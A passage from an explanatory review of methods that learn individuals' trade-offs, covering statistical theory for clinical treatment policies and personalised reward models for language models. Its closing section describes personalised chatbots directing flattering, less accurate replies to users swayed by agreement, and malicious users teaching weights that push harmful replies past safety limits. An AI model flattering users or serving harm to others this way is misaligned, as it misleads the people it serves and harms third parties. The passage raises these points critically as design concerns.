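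Suppose doctors act on a true weight of 0.50, and three equally common kinds of patients have thresholds spread around it. Because of errors in the estimated drug effects, the analyst's thresholds are 0.02 too low for one kind of patient, 0.01 too high for another and 0.07 too high for the third, so doctors appear to switch drugs at 0.48, 0.51 and 0.57. If the doctors are equally reliable with all three kinds, the weight that matches the most prescriptions is the median, 0.51, rather than the average, 0.52. The median of normal errors generally isn't normally distributed, although their average would be.

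The limit distribution has the same form. When everybody has the same weight, the error in the estimate, multiplied by √n, behaves like the number u that minimises

average of r(x) × |e(x) + u × R₀(x)| over patients at the threshold

Here e(x) is the error in the estimated utility difference between the drugs, also multiplied by √n, and R₀(x) is how quickly that difference changes with the weight. The factor r(x) is larger for patients whose doctors are more predictable. The absolute value makes u a weighted median.

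If doctors are equally reliable with all patients, r(x) is a constant and drops out. In very large samples, the accuracy of the weights then doesn't depend on how reliable the doctors are, as long as they don't choose at random. In realistic samples, reliability can matter a lot. In Luckett and colleagues' simulations with 500 patients, the estimated weight had a standard deviation of 0.08 when doctors were right 60% of the time, and 0.01 when they were right 80% of the time. This is probably because doctors' random mistakes add an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That error eventually becomes negligible compared with the error from the drug effects, but it can dominate in a study of ordinary size.

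An analyst who used the normal curve could get the wrong confidence interval. Luckett and colleagues instead use a *parametric bootstrap*:

1. Draw random errors from a normal distribution whose covariance comes from the data.
2. Solve the minimisation to find how far those errors would move the estimated weight.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Divide the movements by √n and use the range that contains the middle 95% of them to form the interval.

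The minimisation requires patients exactly at the threshold, but there are probably none, so the method gives more weight to patients whose estimated utility difference is close to zero. The width of this window around zero shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), where n is the number of patients. For example, a width of n^(−1/5) standard deviations of the utility difference is 0.29 standard deviations with 500 patients and 0.18 with 5,000.

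The theory fails if there are no patients near the threshold, as in the example of 200 prescriptions, where every weight between 0.4 and 0.7 fitted equally well. Luckett and colleagues leave for future work a closer study of how these boundary conditions affect the rate.

### The survey parameters in Latent Utility Q-Learning

Zitovsky and colleagues prove more than Butler and colleagues did about the survey model. Let θ₀ be the true question parameters and θ̂ the estimate that maximises the marginal likelihood together with the prior. Under their conditions, θ̂ approaches θ₀, and

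√n × (θ̂ − θ₀) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹

The matrix I(θ₀) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at the true parameters. More informative answers produce a sharper curve and smaller errors. The normal limit applies here because the probability of each answer changes smoothly with the parameters.

The consistency proof shows that the average log-likelihood in the sample approaches its expected value uniformly over all possible parameters. If the model is identified, the expected value is highest only at θ₀, so the parameters that maximize the sample average must approach θ₀. The prior doesn't affect the limit because its influence fades as the trial grows.

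Zitovsky and colleagues check several of the conditions for their model of the BEST back pain trial. The answer probabilities are continuous in the parameters, and they stay far enough from zero if the parameters have fixed bounds. But Zitovsky and colleagues assume that the model is correct and identified, and that the information matrix is invertible. The matrix is invertible if every small change in the parameters has some first-order effect on the answer probabilities.

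The theorem applies to the highest point of the whole function, which the computer search may not find.

They also prove that the estimated average weights approach the correct posterior averages as the numbers of participants and simulated draws both grow. For the simulation error to be negligible compared with an error of 1/√n, where n is the number of participants, the number of draws generally has to grow faster than n. Their simulations used 2,000 draws even with 4,800 patients. This may do little harm in practice, and an analyst can easily check by repeating the calculation with more draws.

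### Three errors that add up

Zitovsky and colleagues' main theorem concerns the value of the final policy. For K decisions, the loss compared with the best policy is of the order of

r_E + r_Y + (r_V2 + … + r_VK)

- r_E is the typical error in the estimated average weights.
- r_Y is the typical error in the predicted outcomes.
- r_Vk is the typical error in the regression that predicts the value at stage k from the history and treatment one stage earlier.

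"Of the order of" means that, in large samples, the loss is very likely below some constant times this sum. If all three kinds of error approach zero, the policy is consistent. With a single decision, only r_E and r_Y remain.

The proof starts with the last decision. Suppose a patient's correct average weight on relief is 0.60, and treatment A would give expected relief of 8 and clarity of 4, for a utility of 6.4. The analyst estimates the weight as 0.57, relief as 7.8 and clarity as 4.1, so the estimated utility is 6.21. The error of −0.19 has two parts:

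error from the weight: −0.03 × 7.8 + 0.03 × 4.1 = −0.11

error from the outcomes: 0.60 × (−0.2) + 0.40 × 0.1 = −0.08

The utility lost by choosing the wrong treatment is at most the error in the estimated utility of the best treatment plus the error for the chosen one. For example, if every estimated utility is within 0.2 of the truth, the analyst can prefer a worse treatment only if its true utility is at most 0.4 lower.

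At the second-to-last stage, the analyst regresses the estimated values of the last stage on the earlier history. The result contains the errors in those values plus the error of the new regression. Repeating this argument back to the first decision gives the sum in the theorem.

One step in the published proof seems to need an extra condition. Zitovsky and colleagues assume that if one policy's estimated value is never higher than another's, the regression will never predict a higher value for the first policy at an earlier stage. This is true of methods that average the results of similar patients with fixed weights, but not always of ordinary linear regression, which can give some patients negative weight in a prediction. Comparing each choice directly with the true values, as in the example with errors of 0.2, avoids this step, so the theorem probably still holds.

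The error that shrinks most slowly determines the overall rate. If the survey model is correct, the errors in its parameters are of order 1/√n. The error of a flexible regression usually shrinks more slowly. For an outcome that is a smooth function of d characteristics, with s continuous derivatives, Zitovsky and colleagues give the best general rate as n^(−s/(2s + d)). With s = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many participants when there are four characteristics and about 4,000 times as many when there are 20. A correct linear model would need only four times as many. Random forests and neural networks may improve on the general rate if the outcome depends on only a few underlying features.

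The sum can also be much larger than the actual loss, because an error matters only when it changes the treatment. Suppose the true utility difference between two treatments is spread evenly from −2 to 2 across patients, and the analyst overestimates it by 0.2 for everyone. Then 5% of patients get the wrong treatment and lose 0.1 on average, so the loss in value is 0.005. Anyone planning a trial should therefore simulate the likely loss rather than rely on the theorem alone.

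### The constant that the theorem hides

The theorem leaves out a constant that grows with the number of decisions. A regression's error is averaged over the treatments that participants took. But Q-learning passes the highest predicted value back to the previous decision, and that value could belong to the treatment with the largest error.

Suppose four treatments are equally common, and the prediction is wrong by 0.4 for one of them and correct for the others. The typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared error, is √(0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.2. The largest error is twice that. In general, if every available treatment has a probability of at least c,

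largest error ≤ √(1/c) × typical error

Call this factor C. Each step back through the decisions can multiply the existing error by C, so the error at the first decision is at most of the order of

r_V2 + C × r_V3 + … + C^(K−2) × r_VK + C^(K−1) × (r_E + r_Y)

With c = 0.25, C is 2 and the error can double at each step. Eight decisions involve seven steps back from the last to the first, so the factor is 2⁷ = 128. An error of 0.01 points at the last decision could become 1.28 points at the first. Zitovsky and colleagues can drop these factors because the number of decisions stays fixed while the sample grows. But for a trial with a few hundred participants and many decisions, the theorem gives little assurance that the error will be small.

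The factor C is much smaller in a two-stage trial. In Zitovsky and colleagues' simulation of BEST, some participants have six equally likely options at the second stage, so the smallest probability is 1/6 and C is about 2.4. Rare treatments are a bigger concern in data from ordinary care. If doctors choose some treatment only 1% of the time, C is 10.

These factors describe the worst case. To reach 128, the error would have to be concentrated in one treatment at every stage, and that treatment would have to keep getting the highest prediction. If all four treatments have an error of the same size, the largest error equals the typical one and there is no doubling. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when a regression averages over patients.

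In a separate set of simulations, Zitovsky and colleagues varied the number of decisions. With 600 patients, using estimated rather than true weights lowered utility by 0.087 points with two decisions and 0.049 with eight. They suggest that longer treatment histories provide more information about preferences. This result is encouraging about errors in the preference model but less informative about errors in the value regressions, because the policy that used the true weights also relied on estimated regressions.

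### More participants or more answers from each person

A larger trial improves the population estimates, but it can't replace an individual patient's answers. The standard deviation of 0.20 for the patient who answered yes, yes, no would not shrink, because that calculation already used exact answer probabilities.

The best possible average utility in the pain example depends on how many questions each patient answers. The values in the table hold if every question works like the one about a foggy head, each patient's answers are independent given their weight, and the clinic knows the answer probabilities exactly.

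| Questions per patient | Best average utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 6.36 |
| 10 | 6.48 |
| True weights known | 6.50 |

A larger trial moves a clinic's policy closer to the figure in its row. To reach a higher row, the clinic has to ask each patient more questions or collect other evidence, such as satisfaction ratings. Butler's fixed-survey theorem covers growth of the trial within a row, and the oracle theorem applies when the trial and the survey grow together.

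Zitovsky and colleagues' theorem also compares the estimated policy with the best policy given the recorded history, not with one based on the true weights. In their simulations of BEST, the policy based on estimated weights gained less than the one based on the true weights, and adding patients didn't close the gap, which was 0.014 points with 300 patients and 0.015 points with 4,800.

A large trial makes the stated uncertainty more trustworthy. If the survey model and the prior are correct, a posterior probability of 75% comes to mean that about 75% of patients with those answers have that weight. A doctor can then tell which patients need more questions. A consistent method can still give many patients the wrong treatment, because its guarantee applies to the average over everyone with the same recorded history.

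### Identifiability is an assumption

The survey theorem depends on the unproved assumption that the model is identified. Zitovsky and colleagues note that an analyst can check most of the other conditions from the formulas for each answer, but identifiability depends on the probabilities after averaging over everybody's weights, and those probabilities usually have no simple formula. Assuming identifiability is standard for latent variable models.

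If the assumption fails, several sets of parameters fit the answers equally well, and the error r_E may never approach zero. This is dangerous only if the sets put the same patient on different sides of a threshold and so lead to different treatments.

Flexible models make the problem worse. Suppose an analyst drops the logistic curve and lets the chance of a yes be any increasing function of the weight. The analyst could then replace every patient's weight w with w² and adjust each curve so that every patient's chance of a yes stays the same. A patient with a weight of 0.6 would now have a weight of 0.36, and with a threshold of 0.4, the recommendation would change from A to B.

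Fixing the distribution of weights in advance would rule out this change. But then the answers would determine only the order of the patients, and their weights would come from the assumed distribution. Zitovsky and colleagues describe identifiability for flexible preference models as an open problem. They suggest that earlier work on latent variable models may help, as may *proximal causal inference*, which uses imperfect substitutes for unmeasured variables.

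An analyst can partly check a particular model by estimating the information matrix. If the data carry almost no information about some combination of parameters, the matrix is close to non-invertible and the estimates are unreliable. A clearly invertible matrix rules out only nearby parameter values that fit equally well. It doesn't rule out distant ones, such as those produced by reversing the sign of the trait and of every slope. The questions with stated trade-offs described earlier give better protection.

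### What double robustness covers

Zhong and Wang's method, APP-RL, uses a doubly robust estimate of a treatment's average utility, which is consistent if either the outcome model or the model of treatment probabilities is correct.

When both models are wrong, their errors multiply. For patients with the same record, the error that remains in a large sample is

(true utility − predicted utility) × (true probability / estimated probability − 1)

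Suppose the true average utility is 7 and the model predicts 6, while the true probability of treatment is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4. The remaining error is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, compared with 1 from the outcome model alone. If the prediction improves to 6.5 and the estimated probability to 0.45, the error falls to about 0.06.

As noted earlier, this protection does not cover a wrong preference model. If the true weight is w and the estimate is ŵ, the calculated utility is wrong by

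(ŵ − w) × (relief − clarity)

Suppose every patient has w = 0.3 but the survey model gives 0.5. The true values are 5.2 for treatment A and 5.7 for B, but the analyst calculates 6.0 for A and 5.5 for B. Perfect outcome predictions and known treatment probabilities would make these figures more precise but would not correct them. APP-RL would give everyone A, and each patient would lose half a point compared with B.

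Zhong and Wang must still assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that preferences are independent of both treatments and outcomes, given the record and the survey answers.

With several stages, the protection is weaker for the earlier decisions. In an earlier example, APP-RL added 1 point to a patient's utilities of 4 and 5 because the patient had missed the best second treatment, for a total of 10. That extra point comes from the outcome model alone. If the true loss was 2 points, the total should have been 11, and knowing the first-stage treatment probabilities would not correct the error. The method is therefore most reliable when most participants already received good treatment at the later stages, or when the later outcome models are accurate.

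## Learning each user's trade-off in language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face the same problem as the clinic, because users disagree about how much a reply's helpfulness, caution and brevity each matter. The outcome vector here is a list of scores for these qualities, and the data are a user's choices between two replies to the same prompt. A chatbot user can read both replies before choosing, but Zitovsky and colleagues point out that a patient goes through only one course of treatment, so a trial can't provide comparisons of this kind.

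### Updating the weights after one choice

The usual model is

P(user prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = σ(w · (q₁ − q₂))

Here w is the user's list of weights, q₁ and q₂ are the quality scores of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function from the survey models. Researchers call this the Bradley-Terry model. Their word for utility, the weighted sum w · q, is *reward*. A user picks a reply 88% of the time if its reward is 2 points higher than the other's.

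Suppose reply 1 scores 8 for helpfulness, 4 for caution and 5 for brevity, while reply 2 scores 5, 8 and 6. Subtracting reply 2's scores from reply 1's gives 3, −4 and −1. A new user, who is equally likely to be any of three types, chooses reply 1.

| Weights on helpfulness, caution, brevity | Difference in reward | Chance of choosing reply 1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.616 |
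| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −2.0 | 12% | 0.107 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.8 | 31% | 0.277 |

The choice changes the expected weights from 0.33 each to about 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31, which is enough to change the next reply. A draft with 2 more points of helpfulness and 3 fewer points of caution than another was 0.33 points behind before the choice and is about 0.2 points ahead after it.

### One reward for users who disagree

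Most developers have used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) with a single reward for all users, rather than estimating weights for each one. They pool many people's choices, fit the reward to them, and train the language model to write replies that score highly on it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A reward fitted to both users' choices scores the two replies about equally, and neither user gets what they want. When the groups are unequal in size, the fitted reward favours the majority's preference. Suppose 80% of users choose a detailed reply over a short one 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 10% of the time. Users choose the detailed reply in 74% of the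 pooled comparisons, so the fitted reward favours it by about 1 point. The reward would be the same if every user had a mild preference for detail and chose the detailed reply 74% of the time.

A pooled reward can even do worse than the average of everyone's weights. Suppose 60% of users prefer the detailed reply by 2 points and 40% prefer the short one by 4. The average reward is 0.4 points higher for the short reply. But the first group chooses the detailed reply 88% of the time and the second chooses it 2% of the time, so it gets 54% of all choices and the higher fitted reward. This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large differences in reward, so a strong preference produces hardly more choices than a moderate one. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) cite a similar worry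 from earlier work, that a majority's weak preference can override something that matters a great deal to a minority.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the gap between the parameters of a single reward and those of a group's own reward is at least

ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how much its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and D limits the size of the features that describe a reply. If a group's share falls from 50% to 10% and ε stays the same, this minimum gap grows by 80%. They also tested a single reward on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. With equal groups, it predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

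### Personal weights on shared components

Training a separate reward for every user would avoid the averaging but require far more choices than most people will ever make. Poddar and colleagues proposed an earlier solution, *variational preference learning*. One neural network turns a few of a user's choices into a probability distribution over a latent vector, and a second network uses that vector to score replies. The second network can learn to use the vector in any way, so the vector isn't a list of weights.

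More recent methods return to the weighted sum. They give each user a few personal weights on components that everybody shares:

reward of a reply for user i = w_i1 × φ₁(reply) + … + w_iJ × φ_J(reply)

Each φ is a score that a neural network computes from the prompt and the reply. The method learns these components and the weights together from the users' choices, so nobody has to name the components in advance.

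*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies, with entries recording which reply the user chose. Singular value decomposition finds a few patterns that reproduce most of the table, and these provide starting values for the weights and components. The researchers then adjust both to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The starting values matter because only the products of weights and components affect the predictions, so the search has many local peaks. With random starting values, the results varied much more from run to run.

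*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a *low-rank reward model*. It starts with an existing reward model that represents each reply as 4,096 numbers, and learns a linear formula that reduces these to a few components. It fits the formula and the training users' weights on those components together, and counts each user equally, however many choices they made. If every user had the same weights, the model would reduce to a single linear reward, so comparing it with a single linear reward is a fair test of whether personal weights help.

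The methods also differ in which weights they allow. Bose and colleagues require the usual non-negative weights that sum to one, so their model needs one component that rewards short replies and another that rewards long ones. Shenfeld and colleagues let a weight be any number, so somebody who likes long replies can have a negative weight on brevity.

To use the weights, a developer can have the language model write several replies and send the one with the highest reward for that user. This requires no retraining.

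### How many answers a new user must give

Once the components are fixed, each new user adds only a few unknowns, which can be estimated with ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues need 10 to 20 choices from each new user. Bose and colleagues used about four in one dataset, nine in another and 50 in a third.

The number of comparisons needed depends on which replies the user compares. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each pair to test the combination of weights they know least about. If a user's earlier choices show how much they like formality but not how much they like detail, the next two replies should differ mainly in detail. With 15 pairs chosen this way, Shenfeld and colleagues predicted preferences as well as with more than 40 random pairs.

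A user could also give more information per question. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) studied developers who had to balance a model's accuracy against the privacy of its training data. Picking a favourite point on a hypothetical trade-off curve took fewer rounds than choosing between two options at a time. A chatbot could similarly show a reply at five lengths and ask which is best, although reading five replies takes longer than reading two.

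Lee and colleagues replace the regression with a network that estimates a distribution for a new user's preferences from their choices. The weights depend on how close this distribution is to each shared component. Fitting them takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that search for the weights.

They also reduce the predicted difference between two replies when the components rank them differently. Suppose one component scores reply 1 higher by 4 points, another scores reply 2 higher by 2 points, and the user's weights are 0.5 each. The ordinary model predicts a 73% chance of choosing reply 1, and theirs predicts 62%. This reduction makes sense if the weights are equal only because the user has answered few questions. But the formula makes the same reduction for a user whose hundreds of choices show that they value both components equally.

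### Results against a single reward

In the most direct test with people, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 30 choices. The researchers used the first 15 to estimate each person's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between a reply from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a version adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

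This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that tailoring replies to each person made the difference. If most volunteers shared a preference that GPT-4o didn't meet, such as for shorter replies, making the same adjustment for everyone could have won just as often. Giving some volunteers replies adapted to someone else's weights would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Most of the other tests by Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as liking long or short replies. Adapted replies beat unadapted ones 77% of the time after five choices and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning began at 78% but levelled off at 80%. These users suited reward factorisation well because their preferences were combinations of a few shared traits.

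The researchers also compared choices with written instructions. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, includes each participant's description of how a chatbot should behave. Replies that followed these descriptions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, and replies based on five choices did so 77% of the time. However, language models supplied many of the preferences in this test too, because the method needs different people to judge the same replies and PRISM participants rarely did.

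Bose and colleagues measured how often a reward predicts which of two replies a user will prefer. Lee and colleagues later repeated the comparison when testing their own method. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over users in the training data and new users. The PersonalLLM users are simulated and have very diverse preferences. The TL;DR users are paid workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts.

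| Dataset | Single reward (Bose) | Low-rank (Bose) | Single reward (Lee) | Low-rank (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| TL;DR, 100 choices per training user | 60.0 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices per training user | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 |

The gain of 8.5 points on PRISM disappears in the second comparison. Each team was testing its own method against rivals, so neither is neutral. Their set-ups also differed. Bose and colleagues trained only a linear formula on top of a fixed model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a small one. In the second comparison, reward factorisation predicted 94.4% of choices on PersonalLLM for training users but only 81.1% for new ones, while a single reward predicted about 90% for both groups. This may be partly because the data lacked pairs that many users had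 judged.

Lee and colleagues' own method did best on all three datasets, with 95.3% on PersonalLLM. On PRISM, where the preferences come from real people, it beat a single reward by less than 3 points. Personal weights clearly help when simulated users differ a lot, but for real users with a handful of recorded choices, the benefit so far is small or depends on the set-up.

### Training for the worst-served group

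Chakraborty and colleagues keep one language model for everyone and train it to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. This *maximin* approach applies the idea of minimax weight tuning to groups of people. Suppose 80% of users like detail and 20% like short replies, with these rewards:

| Reply | Users who like detail | Users who like short replies | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
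| Detailed | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Short | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 4 |

Maximin training leads to the medium reply, and maximising the average leads to the detailed one. If each person's weights were known, each group would get its favourite reply, and the average would be 7.8.

The method doesn't require users' groups to be known in advance. It assigns each user to the group whose reward best predicts their choices, refits each group's reward to its members' choices, and repeats. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model in that group's favour, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

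Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion parameters and three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 picked the trained model's replies over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 57.5 and 60.0 |
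| Second | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 |
| Third | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |

The largest gains are over the single reward trained on lopsided data. But the maximin model seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is the equal-groups column, where the gain is mostly 1 to 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences that small could be chance.

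Maximin training, like minimax weight tuning, depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, but choices between replies show only differences in reward. If we add 5 to every reward of the users who like short replies, the model predicts the same choices, but their reward for the detailed reply rises to 8 and maximin training would select it. Developers therefore need a common zero point, such as each group's reward for the original model's replies. Poddar and colleagues warn that the scale of the rewards can also differ between users.

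Maximin training makes most sense when a developer knows nothing about the person reading, or when everyone must get the same text, as with a public notice. It needs no stored weights for individual users. But a small group with extreme tastes can have a lot of influence, because the training repeatedly focuses on whichever group is doing worst.

### What comparisons can determine

Finding a user's weights takes few questions if the objectives are known and scored. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies a system in which the effects of every action on every objective are known but the user's weights are not. The user compares two policies or, in another version, two small weighted sets of examples of what could happen. The algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with a number of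 comparisons that grows *quasilinearly*, or only slightly faster than the number of objectives. If the growth is k log k for k objectives, going from 10 objectives to 20 multiplies the comparisons by about 2.6.

Learning a person's trade-off is much harder when the objectives themselves are unknown. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) models one expert who compares two options and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The expert tends to prefer the option that is better in total and to answer "incomparable" when the objectives conflict. The probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the differences between the options across objectives and on how spread out those differences are.

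Even unlimited answers then determine only part of what the expert values:

- The sum of the objectives can be recovered.
- Two objectives can be recovered except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. Differences of 4 and −2 produce the same answers as 2.5 and −0.5 if the expert in the second case is twice as sensitive to conflict.
- Three or more objectives can be replaced by infinitely many alternatives. For example, differences of 3, −1 and 1 have the same sum and spread as differences of about 2.15, 2.15 and −1.31, although a different objective now favours the other option.

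The learned objectives are still safe to use for some purposes. A policy that maximises their sum also maximises the sum of the true objectives. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones.

These results concern one expert, but models with many users have a similar problem, as Shenfeld and colleagues note for their own method. Suppose the true components are helpfulness and brevity, and a user's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The components "helpfulness plus brevity" and "helpfulness minus brevity", with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, give that user the same rewards. Requiring weights that sum to one doesn't fully solve this. If every user's weight on helpfulness is between 0.3 and 0.7, the model could use the mixtures at those two extremes as its components. A user whose true weight on helpfulness is 0.6 would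 then get a weight of 0.75 on the component that favors helpfulness.

This does no harm if the aim is only to predict choices. But caution may not correspond to any single component, which is a problem if a developer wants to tell users their weights or stop anyone's weight on caution from falling too low. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each component based on the replies that scored highest and lowest on it, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Such a label describes the most obvious difference between those replies, but the component may also reward something else.

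### Flattery, privacy and harm to others

Supporters of personal weights argue that people have a legitimate claim to be served differently. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away dishes. Households keep their dishes in different places, so no single arrangement is right for all of them. Poddar and colleagues, like Chakraborty and colleagues, also argue that using a single reward for everyone suppresses the views of minorities. Bose and colleagues add that learning weights from people's choices avoids sorting them by demographic group, which would ignore differences within each group.

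One objection to learning weights from choices is that users sometimes choose the reply that flatters them. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for agreeing with the user, and a flattering one scores 4 and 8. With an average user's weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on agreement, the honest reply wins by 6.9 to 5.2. For a user whose past choices imply weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 6.4 to 4.8. A single reward for all users can also encourage flattery if most people like it, but personal weights would direct the most flattery to the people most easily swayed by it.

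Developers could personalise only the qualities that users can judge for themselves, such as length, tone and the amount of explanation, and hold everyone's replies to the same standard of accuracy. This division is sensible but hard to maintain with learned components, because a component that seems to measure warmth may also reward agreement with the user. Developers would have to check whether personalisation makes replies to factual questions less accurate.

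Learning a user's weights also creates a privacy risk. The company has to link choices to a person, and the weights might reveal something about that person's health, politics or state of mind. Storing the weights on the user's own device and letting the user delete them would reduce the risk. The shared components need separate protection because they come from many people's choices. *Differential privacy*, the subject of Yang and colleagues' paper, adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. The noise usually makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy could protect the people whose choices shaped the components if the developer treats all of one person's choices as a single record, but it can't hide a user's own weights from a system that needs them to write the reply.

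The most serious objection is that replies can affect people other than the user. In the pain example, the patient bears both the pain and the foggy head, so it is reasonable to use the patient's weights. But a user who wants help harassing a colleague may put no weight on what happens to the colleague, and estimating that weight accurately would only make the system better at causing harm.

A natural solution is to set limits that no user's weights can override. The system would discard every reply whose safety score for other people is below a minimum, then use personal weights to choose among the rest. Giving safety a fixed share of the total score is a weaker safeguard. Suppose safety and the user's own reward each count for half. A dangerous reply that scores 10 for the user and 3 for safety gets 6.5, and a safe one that scores 4 and 8 gets 6.0, so the system would choose the dangerous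 reply. A minimum safety score of 5 would rule it out. Raising safety's share to 0.6 would also work here, but small differences in safety would then outweigh users' preferences in everyday replies where nobody is at risk.

Limits narrow the original disagreement but don't remove it, because people differ on what counts as harm and somebody still has to choose one rule for everyone. Broad limits can override minorities just as a single reward does. A common rule is easier to justify when the harm falls on people who have no say in the conversation than when a competent adult accepts a risk to themselves.

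A limit also depends on a safety score that can be wrong. If the system picks the reply a malicious user would like most, it is more likely to pick a harmful one that the score missed when it chooses from 100 replies than from five. Developers therefore need to test the limit with the personal weights switched on, including weights that a malicious user would deliberately teach the system.
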